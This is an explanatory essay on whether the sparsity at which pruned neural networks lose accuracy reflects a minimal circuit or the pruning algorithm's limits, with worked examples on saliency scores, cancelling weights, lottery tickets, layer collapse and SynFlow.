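# Do Pruning Collapse Points Measure a Network's Minimal Circuit or the Limits of the Pruning Algorithm?

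## What is a pruning collapse point, and what is a minimal circuit?

Pruning means removing parts of a neural network, usually after training, while trying to preserve its performance. Engineers prune to save memory and energy. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks prune because a smaller network is easier to understand, and the parts they can't remove seem to be the ones that matter. Both groups find that accuracy holds up for a long while as they remove parts, then drops steeply. The size at which it drops might be the size of the smallest structure that can do the task, or just the size at which the pruning method stops working.

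### Weights, masks and the accuracy curve

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct answers.

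Pruning a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. The usual notation for a pruned network is m ⊙ θ, where θ is the list of trained weights, m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask is the same length as θ and has a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight removed. The number of ones is the surviving size, and the fraction of zeros is the sparsity. A mask that keeps 50 weights out of 1,000 has a surviving size of 50 and a sparsity of 95%. Some papers instead report the density, which is the fraction of weights kept, so a density of 0.8 is a sparsity of 20%.

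Most pruning methods give each weight a saliency score, an estimate of how much the loss would rise without it, and remove the weights with the lowest scores. Magnitude pruning uses the simplest score, the weight's absolute value. One-shot methods remove all the weights at once, while iterative methods remove them in rounds, often with more training in between. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han et al., 2015) used an iterative method to reduce AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, a sparsity of about 89%, with no loss of accuracy.

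As sparsity increases, accuracy tends to go through three stages, which Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) illustrate with an image classifier in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers. Accuracy first rises slightly, because a smaller network picks up less of the noise in its training data. It then reaches a long plateau, perhaps with a slight decline, before falling quickly. The sparsity at which it falls varies a great deal. Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, put the fall at roughly 98% for the convolutional image classifier VGG16 when they removed individual weights. When they removed larger structures, it came at around 90% for the same network and about 60% for a vision transformer.

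### Where exactly is the collapse?

The collapse point is the sparsity beyond which accuracy falls sharply under a given pruning algorithm. Two kinds of rule are commonly used to define a sharp fall.

One way to define a collapse point is by a fixed tolerance. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) define a network's "essential sparsity" as the sparsity at which performance is still within a margin ε of the unpruned network's, but pruning slightly more pushes it outside that margin. They set ε at 1%. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) instead sets the threshold for language models at 90% of the unpruned performance. Performance can cross such a threshold without dropping suddenly. On language modelling, for example, the 2026 paper reports roughly linear degradation beyond 10% sparsity.

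The other kind of rule looks for the bend. Liu and colleagues, whose BRIDGE method deliberately over-prunes a network and then restores some of what it lost, needed an automatic way to find the onset of collapse. They measure accuracy A at a series of sparsity levels and take the first level s at which

A(s+1) − 2A(s) + A(s−1) < −0.5,

where s−1 and s+1 stand for the neighbouring levels. The left-hand side is the second difference: the drop from the level before, subtracted from the drop to the level after, with the sign reversed. It is near zero on a straight slope, however steep, and strongly negative where the slope suddenly steepens.

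The two kinds of rule can disagree. Take an invented network with an unpruned accuracy of 92.0%:

| Sparsity | Accuracy (%) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91.9 | – |
| 50% | 91.6 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 91.2 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 90.7 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 90.1 | −29.5 |
| 90% | 60.0 | – |

A tolerance of one percentage point sets the accuracy floor at 91.0, which puts the collapse point at 60% of weights pruned. The second-difference rule puts it at 80%, as does a floor of 82.8, which is 90% of the original accuracy. Twice as many weights remain at the 60% point as at the 80% point (40% of the original weights compared with 20%).

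The bend rule is sensitive to noise. If the measurement at 60% had been 91.6 instead of 91.2, the second difference there would be −0.9, and the rule would identify a collapse at 60%, even though the curve changes little there. The rule also depends on the spacing of the levels. On a smooth curve, halving the spacing cuts the second difference to about a quarter, so a threshold of 0.5 that catches a bend on a coarse grid may miss it on a fine one.

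The collapse point also depends on the task. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pruned Pythia language models by magnitude and tracked the loss on mathematics, code and question answering separately. The mathematics and code losses rose along curves of the same shape, steeply once sparsity passed 20%. The question-answering loss rose at some sparsities, fell at others and followed no shared curve. A claim that a model "collapses at 60%" should therefore name the task, the algorithm and the rule.

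### Three smallest networks

"The smallest network that can do the task" is ambiguous too. Fix a task, an accuracy target and a trained network with weights θ. At least three numbers then have a claim to the name:

- k_fixed is the smallest surviving size of any mask m for which m ⊙ θ meets the target. Every kept weight stays at its trained value.
- k_retrained is the smallest surviving size of any mask m for which m ⊙ w meets the target for some list of values w. The architecture stays the same, but the kept weights may take new values.
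- k_any is the smallest number of nonzero weights in any network of any design that meets the target.

They always come in the order k_any ≤ k_retrained ≤ k_fixed, because each definition allows everything that the stricter one allows and something more. If a mask works with the trained values, then there are values with which it works, namely the trained ones, so k_retrained cannot exceed k_fixed. And a masked copy of the architecture is itself a network of some design, so k_any cannot exceed k_retrained. (This assumes the same target and the same way of counting throughout.)

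The gaps may be large. When Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet without retraining, they could remove half of the connections without losing accuracy, which began to drop when about a third of the connections remained. With retraining, it began to drop at about a tenth. The first result concerns k_fixed and the second k_retrained. A success after retraining puts no limit on k_fixed, because the working network no longer has its original trained weights. This is easy to lose track of with essential sparsity, for example. Jaiswal and colleagues fine-tune the surviving weights on each task before they measure performance, so their sparsities concern what the surviving connections can be trained to do.

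k_fixed also depends on the particular training run, while k_retrained depends only on the architecture and the task. Han and colleagues found that L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero during training, gave better accuracy straight after pruning than the alternative L2 penalty, and worse accuracy after retraining. Networks of identical shape can differ in how much of them one can remove.

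For interpretability, the relevant number is usually k_fixed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of a network's computation graph that supposedly drives some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers leave it unchanged and hold everything outside it at constant values, such as zero or an average. Using zeros is equivalent to pruning without retraining. But the standard of success is often different, because a circuit has to be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the full network's outputs, including its mistakes, while a pruned network only has to be accurate. If someone retrains the remaining weights, the resulting small network may perform well but still be a poor description of the original network's computation.

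### What success and failure prove

If a pruning run produces a network of k weights that meets the target, the corresponding minimum is at most k. This bound requires only that such a network exists, so it would hold even if we had found the network by a lucky guess.

If the run fails at size k, this shows only that one mask of that size failed. A network of only 100 weights has about 17 trillion masks that keep exactly 10 of them, and the run tested only one of them. One-shot magnitude pruning tests especially few masks because, as Jaiswal and colleagues point out, its masks are nested, so the mask at a higher sparsity keeps a subset of the weights kept at a lower one. A full sweep over the 100-weight network, one weight at a time, therefore tests 101 masks (counting the full and the empty one) out of about 10³⁰. For k_retrained, a failure is even weaker evidence, because training may have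 missed weight values that would have made the failed mask work.

A collapse point is an upper bound on a minimum. Proving that it is the minimum requires ruling out every smaller mask, by exhaustive search or by proof. The bound can be loose even in a tiny network. In *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, Zhang and Papyan (2024) trained networks with four layers, 16 units wide, to classify points on a simple spiral. The best pruning method they tried needed 44 nonzero parameters to reach 95% accuracy, but a search over masks, each trained from random starting values, found a network with 30. That 30 is also an upper bound (on k_retrained), and Zhang and Papyan state that their search isn't guaranteed to find the sparsest network.

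### Smallest, or just impossible to shrink?

A working circuit is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets also works. This is a weaker property than being the smallest working circuit, since a completely different one may be much smaller, but the two are easy to confuse.

Hadad and colleagues have a toy example that makes the difference plain. A network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

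| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The network combines all six by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ XOR x₂, so the output is x₂. The minimum circuit is v₁ alone. But v₂ and v₄ together also compute x₂, and neither does so alone, so that pair is subset-minimal even though it is twice the size of the minimum.

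Greedy pruning does worse here. It starts from all six components and deletes one at a time, provided the output stays correct. It can delete v₆, but then deleting any one of the remaining five breaks the output, so it stops at five components when one would do. The five are not subset-minimal, since deleting v₂ and v₃ together would have kept the output correct. An observer would see perfect behaviour at size five and failure at size four whichever component was deleted next, which would look exactly like a hard lower limit on circuit size.

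Real networks rarely cancel so neatly, and the example proves only that such gaps are possible. Still, anyone who calls a circuit minimal should say which property they mean and what evidence they have for it. *MINAR* (2026) reports recovering "the minimal circuit" for a shortest-path algorithm from a graph neural network. The circuit has 10 parameters, out of a computation graph with 18,240 edges. It matched the full network's performance, which shows that it is sufficient, and removing it destroyed that performance, which shows that the network depends on it. These tests don't rule out a smaller circuit. The evidence against one is an earlier theoretical result that predicted the optimal size of 10.

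MINAR counts edges. Hadad and colleagues count neurons in one of their experiments and convolutional filters in the others, and most of the pruning literature counts weights. These counts can't be converted into each other. For example, a circuit of two neurons with 20 weights each has fewer neurons than a circuit of five neurons with four weights each, but twice as many weights. The choice of unit also limits what a method can remove. In LeNet-300-100, a small digit classifier that Han and colleagues pruned, each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights and 100 outgoing ones, and deleting the neuron removes all of them, useful or not. The gap between 98% and 90% for VGG16 comes from removing different units from the same network.

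### Two readings of a collapse

One view is that the collapse point is a property of the network. On this view, past a certain sparsity too little structure remains for the task, and any competent method will fail at about the same sparsity. Liu and colleagues call the boundary "an intrinsic property of the model" because abrupt collapse appears under both one-shot and iterative pruning and in both convolutional and transformer architectures. Han and colleagues expressed a similar hope in 2015, writing that many rounds of pruning and retraining could find the minimum number of connections, although they described each round as a greedy search. As further evidence, *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) notes that quite different saliency scores give results within one or two percentage points of each other on standard benchmarks. Jaiswal and colleagues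 also found that, up to the essential sparsity, plain magnitude masks were more than 98% similar to masks from an iterative procedure that needs far more compute. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023) makes a narrower claim. It argues that the size of the weights and the sharpness of the loss around them set a fundamental limit for one-shot pruning, but leaves the limit for repeated pruning open.

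On the other reading, the collapse point reflects a limit of the algorithm. The method made a bad cut, or kept the right number of weights but the wrong ones, and a different mask would leave a working network of the same size. *Pruning artificial neural networks* (2020) describes a maximum sparsity for one-shot pruning that gradual pruning exceeds. On AlexNet, Han and colleagues went from a fivefold to a ninefold reduction when they replaced a single aggressive cut with several rounds of pruning.

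The two readings predict different results when only the pruning algorithm changes. If the collapse point reflects the network's minimal circuit, a better algorithm should gain little, and good algorithms should collapse at about the same sparsity. If it reflects the algorithm's limits, it should move to higher sparsity as methods improve, with no reason to stop before the true minimum. The collapse of every method at some sparsity supports neither reading, because at 100% sparsity nothing is left to compute with. This weakens the argument from recurring cliffs. Liu and colleagues themselves say that the exact boundary varies with the pruning setting.

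Agreement between methods is better evidence, especially when the methods are very different. Ten saliency scores that all rank weights one at a time could fail in the same way and collapse well short of the minimum. If another method can prune further before collapse, with the same architecture, target and treatment of the surviving weights, then the old collapse point was not the minimum, and the new one may not be either.

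## Why can scoring weights one at a time miss the smallest network?

Most pruning methods score each weight separately because there are far too many masks to compare. This takes little compute, and it works well if the effect of removing a weight doesn't depend much on which other weights are gone. If the effect does depend on them, the method can remove the wrong weights first and never reach the smallest working network.

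### How the scores work

Most saliency scores come from one approximation. Write w_q for weight number q, and suppose that pruning changes it by δ_q. The loss L then changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ Σ_q g_q·δ_q + ½ Σ_q Σ_r δ_q·H_qr·δ_r.

Here g_q is the gradient, the slope of the loss as w_q changes. H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry H_qq measures how sharply the loss curves when w_q alone changes, and the off-diagonal entry H_qr measures how much a change in w_q alters the slope for w_r. Removing weight q means setting δ_q = −w_q. The four main scores are:

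- magnitude: |w_q|
- first-order: |w_q·g_q|
- Optimal Brain Damage (OBD): ½·H_qq·w_q²
- Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS): w_q² / (2·[H⁻¹]_qq), where H⁻¹ is the matrix inverse of H

Scoring weights by magnitude requires no data. Hoefler and colleagues show that it is a special case of the second-order scores. If every diagonal entry of H is the same positive number and every other entry is zero, ranking weights by the loss they would cause is the same as ranking them by size. In real networks H doesn't have this form, and a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero.

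The first-order score takes little extra compute because training already computes the gradient. But training also drives the gradient towards zero, so the score is of little use once a network has converged. It is more useful during fine-tuning on a new task, while the weights are still changing.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, started from a converged network, so they could drop the gradient term. They also dropped the off-diagonal entries of H, because their network had about 2,600 parameters and the full matrix would have had 6.5 million entries. This amounts to assuming that the increase in loss from removing several weights together is the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. They tested this assumption on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The sum matched the actual increase for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the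 parameters. After that, the loss rose faster than the sum, partly because the off-diagonal terms mattered more as deletions accumulated, and partly because later deletions removed larger weights, for which the whole approximation is less accurate.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the off-diagonal entries. Their method, OBS, looks for the weight that costs least to remove when all the other weights may shift to make up for it. The best shift for weight r is

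δ_r = −w_q·[H⁻¹]_rq / [H⁻¹]_qq.

The OBD score estimates how much the loss rises when a weight is removed and the others stay fixed. The OBS score estimates the rise after the others have adjusted, so it is never higher than the OBD score. After each removal, OBS adjusts the remaining weights, recomputes H⁻¹ and scores those weights again. Hoefler and colleagues note that this is infeasible for modern networks. Large-scale versions remove many weights in each step and treat the correlations between them as negligible, so they ignore some of the interactions that OBS was meant to account for.

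### One-shot pruning, iterative pruning and rewinding

The result of pruning depends on the schedule as well as the score. Iterative pruning rescores the weights after each round, while one-shot pruning scores them only once. Both are greedy because neither restores a removed weight.

The best-known iterative procedure comes from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They were looking for lottery tickets, sparse subnetworks of a randomly initialised network that can train to full accuracy on their own. The procedure is:

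1. Initialise a network at random and save the initial weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fraction of the weights, choosing those with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.

The one-shot version prunes straight to the target sparsity in step 3, and the last step produces a ticket ready to train. The iterative version returns the pruned network to step 2 for another round. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 3.5% are left after 15 rounds.

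Frankle and Carbin compared one-shot and iterative pruning schedules on a LeNet digit classifier with 266,000 weights. After retraining, the one-shot pruned networks were more accurate than the original until about 5.2% of the weights remained, or some 13,800. The iteratively pruned networks stayed more accurate until 3.6% remained, or some 9,600. Both schedules scored weights by magnitude, so the schedule alone made the difference. This may be partly because removing a weight changes how much the others matter, and one-shot pruning doesn't rescore the weights that remain.

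They also kept the masks from the iterative tickets but gave the surviving weights new random starting values. Accuracy then fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, rather than at 2.9% as it had with the original starting values. Between those two sizes, networks with these masks could match the original network's accuracy, since the tickets had done so, but training from the new values didn't reach it.

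Resetting to the initial values doesn't always work either. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it failed on standard versions of several larger image classifiers. For example, a ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights remaining ended up 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. They instead used rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to the values they had at an early step of training. Rewinding ResNet-20 to around step 500 of 63,000 was enough to match the full network's accuracy. However, rewinding doesn't restore any weight that an earlier round removed.

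### A pair that cancels

Suppose that the output of a network is

y = 5h₁ − 5h₂ + h₃,

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of three hidden units. The first two units are identical, so h₁ always equals h₂. The third is uncorrelated with them, and all three have mean 0 and variance 1. The first two terms always cancel, so y is just h₃. The task is to reproduce y, and the loss is half the mean squared error.

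The output is linear in the three weights, so the second-order approximation is exact here. The entries of H are the covariances between the hidden units, which are 1 on the diagonal, 1 between h₁ and h₂, and 0 between h₃ and either other unit.

By magnitude, the scores are 5, 5 and 1. By OBD, they are 12.5, 12.5 and 0.5, which are also the actual losses from removing each weight alone. (The first-order scores are all zero, because the gradient is zero.) Magnitude and single-removal loss therefore agree that h₃ should go first, although it is the only unit that the network needs. With only three weights, it is easy to list every mask:

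| Units kept | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₃ | 0 |
| h₁, h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| h₁, h₃ | 5h₁ + h₃ | 12.5 |
| h₂, h₃ | −5h₂ + h₃ | 12.5 |
| h₁ | 5h₁ | 13 |
| h₂ | −5h₂ | 13 |
| h₃ | h₃ | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0.5 |

h₃ alone solves the task perfectly, but all three masks that keep two weights fail. The best of them keeps h₁ and h₂, always outputs zero, and does no better than an empty network. Greedy pruning removes h₃ first and then one of the other two, so its loss rises from 0 to 0.5 to 13. From these losses, the task appears to need all three weights rather than one.

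The best possible loss at sizes three, two, one and zero is 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Accuracy can therefore fall and then recover as a network shrinks, even with the best mask at every size. So when searching for k_fixed, the smallest mask that works with the trained weights, ruling out every mask of size two does not rule out a mask of size one. It would for k_retrained, because retraining can set extra weights to zero, so any mask that contains a working mask also works.

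The single-weight scores go wrong because they leave out the interaction between h₁ and h₂. When no other weights change, the cost of removing a set S of weights is

½ Σ_{q∈S} Σ_{r∈S} w_q·H_qr·w_r.

For h₁ and h₂ together, this is ½(25 + 25 − 25 − 25) = 0, where each −25 is the cross term 5 × 1 × (−5). Adding their separate scores gives 25. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) makes the general point, which it calls balancing or netting out, that a method that considers weights jointly might be able to remove more of them.

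*The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed around these cross terms. The method fixes the number of weights to remove, starts from a selection based on magnitude, and then swaps removed weights for kept ones when this lowers the estimated loss. If the number is two, magnitude would remove h₃ and, say, h₁, for a loss of 13. Removing h₂ instead of h₃ lowers the loss to 0. One swap is enough here, but in a large network the search covers only a small part of the possible selections, and Yu and colleagues say that solving the selection problem exactly would not scale to networks of reasonable size. The result also depends on the number of weights to remove. If it is one, the best choice is still to remove h₃, and someone who gives up after that failure never tries removing two.

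### What refitting can and can't repair

Suppose we remove h₁ first, despite its high score, and refit the two remaining weights by least squares. Since y equals h₃, and h₂ is uncorrelated with h₃, the best weight for h₂ is 0 and the best weight for h₃ is 1. We can then remove h₂ without increasing the error, which leaves the one-weight solution.

Refitting doesn't help if h₃ goes first. No combination of h₁ and h₂ is correlated with y, so the loss stays at 0.5. (In a deep network, further training could also change the earlier layers until h₁ computed what h₃ used to, but the result would no longer be a part of the original network.)

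OBS gets the order right because its score accounts for refitting the remaining weights. H has no inverse in this example, since h₁ and h₂ are identical. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal. With a constant of 10⁻⁴, the OBS scores are about 0.0025 each for h₁ and h₂ and 0.5 for h₃. OBS therefore removes one of the pair, say h₁, and shifts the weight on h₂ from −5 to about −0.0005. It then removes h₂ with almost no increase in error.

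But OBS is still greedy, so it can also miss the smallest network. Let y = a + b, where a and b are uncorrelated units with variance 1, and let a third unit be c = a + b + noise, where the noise is independent and has variance 0.01. The trained weights on a, b and c are 1, 1 and 0. OBS removes c first because that doesn't raise the loss. Removing either a or b after that raises the loss to 0.5. But keeping only c, with a weight of about 1, would give a loss of about 0.005. If the target allows a loss of 0.01, the smallest network has one weight, and OBS stops at two. It would have to restore c to reach the smaller network. Greedy selection does find the minimum under some conditions, but accounting for interactions doesn't guarantee it.

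### XOR and the MONK's problems

Hassibi and Stork compared magnitude pruning, OBD and OBS on a network that computed XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden units, one output and nine weights, including biases. They trained it to zero error, and then each method removed a different weight. After magnitude pruning or OBD, retraining could not bring the error back to zero. OBS adjusted the other eight weights and had zero error without retraining. When they repeated the test from other starting points, magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes chose a correct weight, while OBS did every time.

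This shows that a single bad removal can do damage that retraining doesn't repair. The other two masks may still be able to compute XOR, because retraining may have missed a solution. Each method removed only one weight, so the test didn't look for the smallest XOR network.

The MONK's problems are three artificial classification tasks whose data come from known logical rules. Hassibi and Stork compared OBS with networks that Thrun and colleagues had trained on these tasks using weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not run magnitude pruning or OBD on them. OBS matched the accuracy of the weight-decay networks on all three tasks, with 100% on test data for the first two and 97.2% for the third.

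*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up paper by Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993), contains a more useful comparison for judging what a final network size means. It compares networks pruned for the same three tasks with full OBS and with a version that reduced computation by keeping only five dimensions of the inverse Hessian. Validation error determined when to stop pruning in both cases.

| Task | Weights before pruning | Full OBS | Cheaper OBS |
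|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 28 |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 (16 in the follow-up) | 27 |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 11 |

Pruning with an approximation of the Hessian instead of the full matrix left 1.7 to 2.8 times as many weights. Someone who used only the approximation could have concluded that the first task needs 28 weights, when 14 were enough. Even 14 may not be the minimum. Hassibi and Stork thought the pruned networks were simple enough to recover the logical rules from, but we can know the rules without knowing the fewest weights that can implement them.

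The follow-up also compared OBS with OBD on an artificial classification task, using a 64-weight network. OBD retrained the network for 60 rounds after each removal, while OBS did no retraining. Their training errors were similar for the first few removals. OBS then did better until it had removed 24 weights, after which it did badly too. Hassibi and colleagues suggest that the second-order approximation may have broken down at that point, which would make this second collapse another failure of the method.

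These results are more than thirty years old and come from networks with tens of weights, so they don't establish that second-order scores have the same advantage today. Retraining can make up for much of a poor choice of weights to remove. Hoefler and colleagues describe one comparison on a ResNet-50 in which a second-order method finished only 0.4 percentage points ahead of magnitude pruning.

### How common are cancelling parts?

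The example leaves open how often trained networks contain pairs like h₁ and h₂.

Training can leave a cancelling pair in place. If the hidden units are fixed, the gradients for the weights on h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and never reduces the difference between them. A pair that starts at 5 and −5 stays there. But weight decay would shrink both weights to zero, after which any of the scores would discard them. Networks also usually start with small weights, and magnitude pruning removes a pair at 0.05 and −0.05 early, so a cancelling pair is a problem only when its weights are large.

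Training can produce large output weights of opposite sign. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes regions of the loss landscape where the input weights of two neurons converge while their output weights diverge to plus and minus infinity. The loss falls very slowly as this happens. Such a pair looks much like h₁ and h₂, but it isn't redundant. The small difference between the two neurons, multiplied by the huge output weights, produces a useful function (a gated linear unit), which removing both neurons would destroy. So large weights of opposite sign on near-identical units don't prove that the units are dispensable.

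Plain duplicates are easier to look for. If two neurons always have the same output, one can delete either and add its outgoing weights to the other's without changing the network's function. Hoefler and colleagues report that a method for merging similar neurons worked well on small networks but removed less from large ones. This suggests that there is less to gain from merging near-duplicates in large networks. However, the method compared neurons by their weights, so it would miss pairs that compute the same thing in different ways.

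Interactions between weights seem to be common, since Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian for every problem they studied. Removing two weights together raises the loss by less than the sum of their scores when w_q·H_qr·w_r is negative, and by more when it is positive. In Le Cun and colleagues' digit network, the loss after many deletions was higher than the summed scores predicted, the opposite of what happens with a cancelling pair. But that result covered only the weights that OBD deleted. It would not have revealed a group of high-scoring weights that cancel one another, because OBD would have kept them.

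## What breaks in a network when its accuracy collapses?

A collapse might mean pruning has removed structure the task requires. Accuracy can also fall to chance because the mask has cut every route from input to output, or because the surviving weights feed into stored constants that no longer match them. In those cases, another mask of the same size, or the same mask with a small repair, might still work.

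### Layer collapse

Layer collapse happens when a method removes every weight in one layer although it could have removed weights elsewhere. Unless the network has skip connections, which carry the signal around a layer, no signal gets past the empty layer, so the output is the same for every input and further training can't help. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied this failure in networks that they pruned at random initialisation and trained afterwards.

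Tanaka and colleagues measure pruning by the compression ratio, which is the original number of weights divided by the number that remain, so a sparsity of 99% is a compression of 100. A plain network with N weights in L layers has a maximal compression of N/L, because each layer must keep at least one weight. An algorithm's critical compression is the highest ratio it reaches without layer collapse, the removal of every weight in a layer. They propose that critical compression should equal maximal compression, so that an algorithm never empties a layer when another mask of the same size would avoid doing so.

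A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 32, 256, 256 and 16 weights in its four layers, 560 in total. Its maximal compression is 560/4 = 140, which leaves one weight in each layer. Many algorithms empty a layer long before that, partly because of the scores they assign to weights.

Many gradient-based scores are close to the form w·∂R/∂w, where R is a number computed from the network's output, such as the loss. Scores of exactly this form obey a conservation law. For a unit that replaces negative values with zero, the scores of the incoming weights and bias have the same sum as the scores of the outgoing weights. Each sum measures how R responds when those parameters are all scaled by the same small percentage. Scaling the incoming weights and bias up by 1% scales the unit's output up by 1%, which has the same effect on the rest of the network as scaling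 the outgoing weights up by 1%. The same argument applies to whole layers, so every layer of a fully connected network without biases has the same total score.

A large layer therefore divides its total score among more weights. In the 560-weight network, the average score in the last layer is 16 times the average in either middle layer, whatever the task. Tanaka and colleagues tested two one-shot methods with scores close to this form, SNIP, which uses the first-order score |w·g|, and GraSP, which also uses the Hessian. In the image classifier VGG-19, the average score in a layer was roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size for both methods, and both pruned the largest layer most heavily.

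Other rules empty other layers. Random pruning removes about the same fraction of every layer, so the smallest layer runs out first. Magnitude pruning at initialisation empties the widest layers first, because common initialisation schemes give wider layers smaller weights. Suppose that we want to keep 17 of the 560 weights, a sparsity of 97%:

| Rule | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
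| No pruning | 32 | 256 | 256 | 16 |
| Same fraction from every layer | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One-shot conserved score, equal within each layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Both masks disconnect the network, but in different places, and 17 weights are more than four times as many as a path needs.

### How SynFlow avoids it

Scoring the weights again after each round helps prevent layer collapse. Once a round has shrunk the largest layer, that layer's total score is divided among fewer weights, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers. Tanaka and colleagues think this is also why iterative magnitude pruning usually avoids layer collapse. During gradient descent with very small steps, w²/2 changes at the rate −w·∂L/∂w, which has the conserved form, so the sum of squared weights changes by the same amount in every layer. Training therefore tends to bring these sums closer together. In their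 experiments, iterative magnitude pruning also suffered layer collapse when it used too few rounds.

Their own method, SynFlow, gets the same balance without training or data:

1. Replace every weight with its absolute value, set every input to 1, and add up the outputs. The result, R, is a sum over all the paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of its weights.
2. Score each weight by w·∂R/∂w, which is the part of R that comes from paths through that weight.
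3. Remove the lowest-scored weights anywhere in the network. For a target compression ρ and n rounds, round k leaves a fraction ρ^(−k/n) of the original weights.
4. Score the remaining weights again and repeat until round n. Tanaka and colleagues used 100 rounds.

A tiny example shows how this differs from magnitude pruning. Let one input feed two hidden units, which both feed one output. The path through the first unit has weights 3 and 0.5, and the path through the second has weights 0.4 and 2. If only two weights can stay, magnitude pruning keeps the 3 and the 2, which lie on different paths, so nothing reaches the output. In SynFlow, R is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. Both weights on the first path score 1.5 and both on the second score 0.8, so SynFlow keeps a complete path. (The scores in each layer add up to 2.3, as the conservation law requires.)

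The guarantee against layer collapse holds because any set of weights that separates input from output has a total score of at least R. If the weights removed in one round have a total score below R, they can't include such a set. The proof assumes that each round stays under this limit whenever it can. In VGG-19, Tanaka and colleagues found that 100 rounds on the schedule above met this condition for compressions up to 1,000, while a schedule with linearly increasing compression did not. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step that many image classifiers use between layers, breaks the conservation law, so Tanaka and colleagues effectively switch it off while computing the scores.

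Across 12 combinations of image classifier and dataset, SynFlow gave the best accuracy above a compression of about 32. Below that, SNIP and GraSP sometimes did better. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) notes that SynFlow can compress VGG-16 by a factor of 100,000, to a few hundred weights, and the network can still be trained to better than chance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. SNIP fails at a factor of 100 and GraSP at 1,000. SNIP's collapse at a factor of 100, or 99% sparsity, therefore doesn't show that 1% of the weights is too few to learn anything.

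### Why four weights are a limit on paths, not on the task

SynFlow prunes without using the data. Given the same initial weights, it would produce the same mask for an easy task, a hard one or one with random labels, so its limit of N/L can't measure what a task requires.

Pruned to four weights, the 560-weight network is a chain with one unit in each layer. It uses only one of its two inputs, and its output can either only rise or only fall as that input increases. A cut-off on the output can therefore split the data only at a single value of that input, which isn't enough to separate the classes in XOR or in Zhang and Papyan's spiral. A fifth weight could bring in the second input, but the output would still depend only on a weighted sum of the two, so the boundary between the classes would be a straight line.

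The network needs at least four weights to stay connected, but it may need many more to perform the task. If a layer collapses while more than four weights remain, the pruning method chose a bad mask, but a mask that avoids layer collapse can still be bad. A stricter test of SynFlow is whether it finds a small solution that researchers hid in a network beforehand.

### Disconnected paths

Magnitude pruning disconnected the tiny two-path network even though it kept one weight in each layer. This is a separate failure from layer collapse, and it is easy to cause at high sparsity. Suppose that we keep 4, 5, 4 and 4 weights in the layers of the 560-weight network, chosen at random within each layer. The full network has 2 × 16 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 paths, and each one survives with probability

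(4/32) × (5/256) × (4/256) × (4/16) ≈ 0.0000095.

The expected number of surviving paths is about 0.08, so at least 92% of these masks have no complete path at all.

Before a network is cut off completely, it accumulates dead weights, which survive pruning but don't lie on any path from input to output. Vysogorets and Kempe call the usual count of removed weights direct sparsity, and they propose effective sparsity, which counts the dead weights as removed too. In their illustration, a network has 21 connections and pruning removes 11. Five of the remaining ten lead nowhere, so the direct sparsity is 11/21, or 52%, and the effective sparsity is 16/21, or 76%. (A unit with no live inputs may still pass on a constant from its bias, but in a fully connected network one can add that constant to the biases of the next layer.)

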